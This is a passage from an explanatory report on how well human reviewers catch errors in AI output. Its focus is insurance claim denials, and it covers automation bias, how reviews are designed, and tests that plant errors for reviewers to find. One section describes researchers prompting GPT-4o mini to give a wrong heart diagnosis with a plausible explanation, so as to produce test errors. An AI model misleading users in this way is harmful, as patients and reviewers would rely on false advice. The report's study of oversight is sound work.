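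*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this accident as a natural experiment, comparing the scores staff saw with recalculated scores they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow the software when the displayed score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to reject the highest-risk referrals.

Unlike many claims reviewers, the staff had information from the call itself and could look at the same records that the software had misread. A nurse is in a similar position only if they can open the chart, not just an AI summary of it. The study is limited because most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and because a "right" score was only what the model would have calculated from correct data, which could still be a poor estimate of the danger to a child.

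Evidence from courts is less encouraging. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe earlier research on tools that predict whether a defendant will miss court or be rearrested. Judges varied widely in how often they followed the recommendations, and in one study they overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Maryland, where clerical mistakes sometimes produced the wrong recommended sentence, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high but were more likely to accept mistakenly low ones for violent offences. The Greek teachers showed the reverse pattern, so reviewers do not always accept errors that are too harsh. An overall override rate would not show how overrides differed between judges, by defendants' race, or by the direction of the error.

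A trial with pathologists also found less harm than the mammogram study. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested a real AI model, which displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations (about 2%). In 12 of those 120 (10%), the pathologist's reading met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Pathologists may not have caught all of the other 108 errors, since they may have got some of those cases wrong both with and without AI.

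*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a chatbot prepared assessments for specialists before they saw the patients. The researchers could not distinguish these specialists' notes from those of colleagues without this help, which suggests that the specialists did not simply copy the AI. However, they also examined the patients themselves, which a reviewer at an insurer normally can't do.

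### Why reviewers miss errors

De-Arteaga and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that time pressure and complex tasks may make people rely too much on automated advice, a tendency called automation bias. In a Boston University experiment described by Scientific American, researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources wrongly and struggles with complex mathematics. Those warned about the summaries checked them more often, but the warning about mathematics had no significant effect. Some students blamed the time limit, which the researchers had included to imitate real deadlines. Cigna's doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, and at that speed automation bias hardly matters because there is no time to weigh other evidence.

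Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. In laboratory searches, people generally miss a larger share of targets when the targets seldom appear. In the study of AI-written clinical notes, 1.47% of sentences contained hallucinations, or about one for every 67 sound sentences. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that such rates are low enough to escape notice in a single document but add up over thousands. The pathologists' results suggest that rarity does not make failure inevitable.

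*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, distinguishes false statements, which a reader can check against the record, from omissions, which a reader can find only by redoing the work. If a summary of a 300-page chart leaves out the note that the patient fell twice last week, a nurse who verifies every sentence in the summary will not find the omission. Checking each line of a roof estimate likewise won't reveal that it leaves out a slope.

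Expertise helps reviewers catch AI errors, but not reliably. The most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced. Yet Digital Health Insights reports on experiments in which doctors seemed no better at noticing an AI's classification errors than the lay people in an earlier study. Confidence with technology is different from subject expertise, and the Greek teachers who had the most of it deferred to the AI most. For the roof claim, an adjuster who has repaired tile roofs would probably catch more errors than one who has only completed a course on AI.

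The evidence that explanations help reviewers notice bad AI advice is weak. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding analyses written by a language model to another system's predictions did not significantly change how often people accepted incorrect predictions. A model's stated confidence is also a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 questions of Indian contract law. Between 6.7% and 31.7% of their answers were wrong despite a self-rated confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10.

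Reviewers check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment*, in Accounting Today, describes another experiment on auditors. A tool's apparent sophistication swayed the auditors' conclusions unless a supervisor had said the auditors were not sensitive enough to signs of a misstatement.

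Naming the AI as a colleague may weaken that sense of responsibility. *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes a company whose AI agent is called Kevin, where people ask why Kevin made a mistake when something goes wrong. Wiles and colleagues found that calling the drafter an "AI employee" instead of an AI tool had no significant effect on the managers they surveyed as a whole. But about a quarter of the managers worked at companies that list AI agents on their organisation charts, and in this group the label lowered a combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms by about 16%. These managers also assigned less of the responsibility to themselves. The subgroup result needs repeating before an expert relies on it.

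Accountability can also discourage checking. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* reports an experiment in which managers penalised people who ignored AI recommendations, even when those people knew better. A nurse who risks a bad evaluation for departing from the software has a reason not to look for its errors, which is why the discipline and pay records in *Lokken* matter.

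*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its answer before forming their own view, especially if the answer came with an explanation. It is less certain whether seeing the AI's answer first makes diagnoses worse. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Deferring to an AI that is usually right raises the average score but does harm in the few cases where the AI is wrong.

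### How far the results carry over to claims

Most of the experiments gave reviewers better conditions than the nurse with 200 denials a day. The Pakistani physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and the managers had four minutes per document if they reviewed all five. The nurse has 2.4 minutes per denial and must keep going all day. People in experiments also usually know they are being studied, which probably makes them more careful.

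Insurance reviewers also have different financial incentives from doctors, because accepting a wrong denial saves the insurer money. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may see the patient get worse, but a reviewer may never hear about a wrong denial because most people don't appeal. This lack of feedback makes it hard for reviewers to learn which of the software's mistakes to look for.

Other differences favour the insurer. Researchers often plant errors at unrealistically high rates, as in the mammogram study, where 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. Such an experiment can measure how people respond to a wrong suggestion, but it greatly exaggerates how many wrong decisions would result in practice. Claims staff also use the same software for months and may learn its typical errors, such as mistaking lichen for hail damage, while participants in most of these studies had only minutes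 or hours. Some claims questions are also much simpler than a diagnosis, such as whether a premium arrived before the policy lapsed, which only requires comparing two dates.

The type of task probably matters more than the industry. An adjuster comparing a classifier's labels with photographs does work similar to the radiologists', and a reviewer checking a repair estimate does work similar to the finance managers'. A nurse predicting how many days of care a patient needs is closer to the hotline staff, because no one can look up the right answer. Even so, an expert should not use the 42% catch rate from the managers' experiment to tell a jury that a particular insurer's reviewers miss 58% of errors. The studies support the more modest opinion that qualified people often miss errors in AI output, and that a reviewer's approval alone is therefore weak evidence that the output was right. Measuring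 an insurer's actual rate would require testing its own reviewers on the kinds of files they handle.

### Whether better AI makes the remaining errors harder to catch

The studies of physicians used models that are now much less capable than the best ones. A newer model would make fewer errors, but reviewers might catch a smaller share of them, either because the errors are subtler or because they stop looking for them.

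Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested the first possibility with face recognition. They collected pairs of photographs of different people that four commercial algorithms had wrongly matched, some only at a lenient setting and others even at a very strict one. The 801 reviewers, who had no training in comparing faces, caught some of the errors at every setting but did worse on pairs matched at stricter settings because those faces were harder to tell apart. Automation bias cannot explain this result, since the reviewers never saw the algorithms' decisions.

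Reviewers' performance also depended on which algorithm had made the errors, although all four were about equally accurate. An insurer choosing between two equally accurate products might therefore do better with the one whose errors its adjusters can catch more easily.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people put in less effort when the AI is better. In a field experiment, 181 professional recruiters reviewed nearly 8,000 résumés with help from AI of varying quality. Recruiters with lower-quality AI spent more time on each résumé and judged candidates more accurately than those with better AI, who were more likely to follow its recommendation.

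Neither study involved a language model, and nobody seems to have given claims reviewers the output of successively better models to see how their catch rate changes. But a falling catch rate would not necessarily leave claimants worse off. Suppose an old tool is wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims and reviewers catch 60 of those errors, so 40 get through. If a new tool is wrong on 20 claims and reviewers catch only four, 16 get through. Even if they caught none, only 20 would get through, half as many as before. Cutting errors to a fifth can let more through only if reviewers used to catch more than 80% of them, which is well above the rate in the managers' experiment.

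The average is little comfort to a person whose claim is among the 16. With the old tool, the insurer could cite the 60 corrections as proof that its reviewers were catching errors. Reviewers now catch one error in five, so the insurer would have to defend the denial mainly on the accuracy of the new software.

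## Designing a human review and testing it

A human review can take a great deal of staff time and remove few errors. Suppose an insurer's tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 40% of the errors. That is roughly the rate in the experiment where managers checked budgets and job descriptions. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 1% of the 950 correct recommendations, about 30 of the original errors remain and 9.5 new ones are added, for a total of 39.5. At ten minutes per file, the review takes about 167 hours and removes a net 10.5 errors.

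In general, if *N* is the number of outputs, *e* the share that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer changes:

Errors after review = *N* × [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*]

Review stops helping when it adds as many errors as it removes:

Break-even catch rate = (1 − *e*)*f* / *e*

In the example, a reviewer must catch 0.95 × 0.01 / 0.05, or 19%, of the tool's errors to avoid lowering overall accuracy. If a better tool were wrong on only 1% of outputs, a reviewer who still wrongly changed 1% of the correct ones would have to catch 99% of the errors. An insurer therefore needs to reduce wrong changes as well as missed errors, for instance by asking reviewers to cite the page or photograph that justifies each change.

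The formula gives all errors equal weight. If reviewers look only at denials, and the insurer considers a wrongful denial five times as serious as an unnecessary payment, the break-even rate falls from 19% to about 4%.

### Which outputs to review

Reviewing only the riskiest outputs can leave fewer errors than reviewing all of them. Suppose the insurer can identify 200 risky outputs that contain 35 of the 50 errors. The same reviewer would correct 14 of those errors and add fewer than two, leaving about 38 across all 1,000 outputs. That is slightly fewer than would remain if they reviewed every output, for a fifth of the work. The other 800 outputs contain so few errors that this reviewer would add more than they removed.

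The difficulty is finding the risky outputs. A score close to the threshold, a large sum, or missing evidence, such as an unphotographed roof slope, is a more promising sign of risk than a language model's stated confidence. Denials and reductions belong among the risky outputs whatever their score, because the claimant bears the loss from a mistake and several states require a clinician to decide medical-necessity denials.

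Selective review also means that nobody looks at the other 15 errors. The insurer should fully check a random sample of the outputs it would otherwise skip, or it won't notice if they get worse. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, gives a rule for when to stop reviewing a type of output altogether. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, someone has to check about 300 files in a row and find no errors. For other limits, the number of files is about 3 divided by the limit.

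### Who reviews, and what the insurer rewards

Subject expertise helps but is not enough, and it costs more per hour. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's answer was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. When the AI also gave written reasons, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Training in AI is not enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who had taken a course on AI still did worse with faulty advice.

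Reviewers' incentives may matter as much as their qualifications. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice almost never declined to answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, people asked for the advice less and answered more accurately. An insurer could reward reviewers for accuracy on audited files instead of the number of files they close, and let them mark a file "cannot tell" and refer it to someone else. Some claims would take longer, and a few reviewers would probably refer every hard file.

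### What the reviewer sees first

A common proposal is to have reviewers reach their own answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar designs on 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI system suggested an answer and was wrong on about a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing functions because they are meant to make people think before they accept an answer.

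When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, and people in the forcing designs did so 27% of the time. People with no AI were right about the same meals 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad suggestions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. Across all the meals, they were no more accurate than showing the suggestion immediately, and people found them more complex.

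A more recent trial with doctors and a language model gives less support to judging first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. They scored 85% when the AI answered first, 82% when they answered first and 75% without the AI. The difference between the two AI groups could be chance, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. Among doctors who followed the instructions, judging first also took about a minute and a half longer per case. The AI alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it, so they gained mainly by following good advice. The trial therefore doesn't show which order catches more errors.

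The study revealed a design fault that an insurer could easily repeat. Doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of those cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had answered first. If an adjuster's opinion goes into the prompt, the AI's agreement is weak evidence that the opinion is right. The software should generate and store its answer first, then hide it until the adjuster has recorded theirs.

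Having the reviewer judge the evidence before seeing the AI's answer suits a short question, such as whether hail or wear cracked a tile. It is impractical for a summary of a 300-page medical chart, because the reviewer would have to write a summary too. They could still read the most important pages before reading the AI's summary.

### Explanations, warnings and sources

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of making people more careful with advice from GPT-4o. The 400 participants answered difficult logic questions from a law school admission test, saw the advice, and could then change their answers. The table covers only the cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

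| What people saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| Advice with a reminder to verify it | 71% | 56% |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Reasoning without the answer | 58% | 63% |

Leaving out the answer and highlighting each made people reject more wrong advice, but apparently more right advice too. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between rejecting wrong advice and accepting right advice, but not in a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar. None of the three significantly raised the share of correct final answers. A reminder is easy to add, but reviewers who see the same one on every file for months will probably stop noticing it.

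Explanations can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer from an AI. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested 308 people on obscure factual questions. When the model's answer was wrong, people were right 22% of the time if they saw only the answer, 17% if it came with an explanation, and 32% if it came with links to sources but no explanation. When the model was right, the explanation raised their accuracy from 67% to 78%. The explanation made people agree with the model more in both cases. People clicked a link only about a quarter of the time.

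The best display therefore depends partly on how often the tool is wrong. Half of the model's answers in that experiment were wrong, and people were right most often overall when they saw links without an explanation. If only 5% of the model's answers had been wrong, and people had judged right and wrong answers as accurately as they did in the experiment, explanations alone would have beaten links alone by about 75% to 71%. But the people who received wrong answers would still have done better with links. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar problem in a newer experiment, where the way the AI's advice was broken down and explained changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told right advice from wrong.

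A warning that changes from case to case has produced a more promising result. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and traffic light averaged from three other language models. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure, and the light may stay green if all the models make the same mistake. Running three more models on each file would probably cost far less than a few extra minutes of a nurse's time.

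### What to check, for how long, and what to record

Since most people don't open links unprompted, the insurer should specify what reviewers must compare with the source. For a medical summary, that could be every fact on which the denial depends, plus a fixed part of the chart, such as the last two weeks of nursing notes, regardless of what the summary contains. Reading the notes takes longer, but checking only the facts in the summary would never reveal an omission. For the roof estimate, the reviewer would compare the labels closest to the threshold with the photographs and make sure that every slope appears.

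Lijo's paper includes a simple model of how the catch rate rises with time. If a reviewer needs *κ* minutes on average to find an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is:

Catch rate = 1 − exp(−*V* / *κ*)

If finding an error takes five minutes on average, a nurse who spends 2.4 minutes on each denial would catch 38% of the errors. Spending five minutes per file would raise this to 63% and ten minutes to 86%, so each extra minute adds less than the one before. The model assumes that the reviewer searches steadily and would eventually find any error. That is too optimistic for a nurse who sees only a summary, and Lijo did not test the model on people.

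The model also gives the amount of checking that is worthwhile. If an error takes ten minutes to fix now but ten hours to sort out later, and the tool is wrong 5% of the time, reviewers should spend about nine minutes checking each file. If sorting it out later takes less than about 110 minutes, checking isn't worthwhile. These results depend on whose losses the insurer counts. A wrongful denial that nobody appeals may cost the insurer nothing but set the patient's recovery back by months, so an insurer that counts only its own time will allow too little time for checking.

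Reviewers also need an accurate figure for the tool's error rate. Lijo had one AI model check business briefs drafted by another. The checking model let no wrong figures through when it was given the true error rate. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. A vendor's inflated accuracy claim might also make human reviewers check less carefully, but the experiment did not include human reviewers.

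Besides the trace of the AI output, the record should contain the reviewer's own first answer, the source pages they checked, and each change they made and why. This might add a minute or two per file, and hurried reviewers will paste in the same sentence every time. Asking reviewers for one relevant fact that is in the source but not in the AI's output would make this harder to do.

### Second readers and AI checkers

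A second reader doubles the cost of review and may remove few additional errors. If someone with the same rates reviewed all 1,000 outputs after the first reviewer, the total would fall from 39.5 errors to about 33. The second reader would probably catch a smaller share, because the first has already removed the easier errors, and below 24% the second review would add more errors than it removed. There seems to be no recent trial of second human readers for language-model output. An insurer might use second readers only for large denials and a random sample, and hide the first reviewer's decision so that the second cannot simply agree with it.

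AI checkers are cheap enough to run on every file, but they raise false alarms and miss some kinds of error. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors planted in legal citations, but only 40.8% of its flags were right. Anthropic's Claude Code agent, running Opus 4.8, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were right. Newer models may do better on both measures. About half of the brief excerpts in the test contained a planted error. Errors are rarer in ordinary work, so a larger share of the flags would be false there.

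Language models are much weaker at detecting omissions. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, reports that models could usually tell notes with added or altered content from clean ones, scoring 0.79 to 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They scored only 0.50 to 0.63 when content was missing, and rewording their instructions did not fix this at the computing budgets typical in practice.

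In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and found that a second AI check scored higher in a fresh session (28.6%) than in the session that had produced the document (21.7%). The score combines finding errors with avoiding false alarms. But the fresh check was not significantly better than a single check in the original session, which scored 27.1%.

Ordinary code is better for any check that follows a fixed rule. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), rule-based checks caught all 27 planted defects, while a language model with one general prompt caught 11. The developers were testing their own system, so the perfect score is weak evidence about errors they did not anticipate. Still, an insurer can cheaply use code to confirm that an estimate adds up, that the loss falls within the policy period, and that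 a quoted exclusion appears word for word in the policy.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange et al., 2024) proposes putting mistakes into AI output to see whether staff notice, much as companies test employees with fake scam emails.

If reviewers catch 24 of 60 planted errors, the catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 53%. With 240 errors and the same rate, the interval narrows to about 34% to 46%. These figures describe the group. If six reviewers each saw ten of the 60 errors, a reviewer who caught four could have a true rate anywhere from 17% to 69%, which is far too uncertain to justify disciplining that reviewer.

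The test must also include correct outputs, to measure how often reviewers spoil them. If they wrongly change three out of 300, the rate is 1%, but the confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.9%. At 2.9%, reviewers checking a tool that is wrong 5% of the time would have to catch 55% of its errors to fix as many outputs as they spoil, so even this fairly large test could not rule out that the review does more harm than good.

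Planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones. The best source is mistakes already found in validation, appeals or audits, which the insurer can copy into similar files. Invented errors may be too obvious, such as a roof larger than its plot, and would then make the catch rate look too high. The set should include omissions, and errors that favour each side. Hunter and colleagues also suggest instructing the model to mislead the user, and show GPT-4o mini giving a wrong heart diagnosis with a plausible explanation. This quickly produces many errors, but they may not be the kind the tool makes by itself.

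The planted errors also need to be rare, because a burst of them would put everyone on alert. The nurse handles 4,000 denials in 20 working days, so 60 planted errors would be 1.5% of the files.

Hunter and colleagues describe a trade-off between realism and risk. Unannounced tests during normal work show how people behave, while a separate test environment prevents harm. An insurer can get most of the realism without touching a live claim by putting altered copies of closed claims into the ordinary queue, with the names and dates changed, and programming the system so that these files cannot trigger a letter or payment. Someone outside the review team should keep a list of the test files, remove them afterwards and confirm that nothing reached a claimant. The test files also take up reviewers' time, so real claims will wait longer unless the insurer allows for this.

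Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. Hunter and colleagues recommend explaining the results to them afterwards and watching morale, because people who expect tricks may start rejecting good advice. An insurer may worry that a policyholder's lawyer will obtain the results and show a jury the 40% figure, but without a test it would have no measurements to use in defending the review.

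### Green's and Elish's objections

Some critics think requiring human review can make things worse. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies and argues that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although most of the evidence suggests they cannot. He says the promise of oversight then helps to legitimise flawed systems, because an agency or vendor can answer criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm.

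Green was writing about governments, but insurers defend their denial software in the same way. A planted-error test would provide some of the evidence Green asks for, but it would not show whether the insurer should be using the software.

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person closest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the moral crumple zone protects the system "at the expense of the nearest human operator". The nurse did not choose the software or the target of 200 denials a day, but their name may be on the denial letter. The insurer would normally pay any damages, but it could still call the denial one nurse's mistake and leave the software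 and the target unchanged. Recording the reviewer's workload and instructions next to their name would make it easier to hold managers responsible for setting them.

One reason to keep human review is that it has benefits a catch rate does not measure. A reviewer can explain the decision to the patient's doctor and answer questions about it under oath. On appeal, a person can consider facts the software never received, such as that the patient lives alone on the third floor, and make an exception. People may also notice when a whole batch of results looks wrong, as some child-welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County seem to have done.

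These are good reasons to involve a person, but they support careful review much more than quick approval. A nurse with 2.4 minutes has no time to hear from anyone. At that speed, approving 500 denials takes 20 hours, which would be enough time to spend an hour on each of 20 contested denials. But if all the staff time went to appeals, most patients would depend entirely on the accuracy of the software, because most never appeal. The insurer would therefore still need to check a random sample of uncontested denials.
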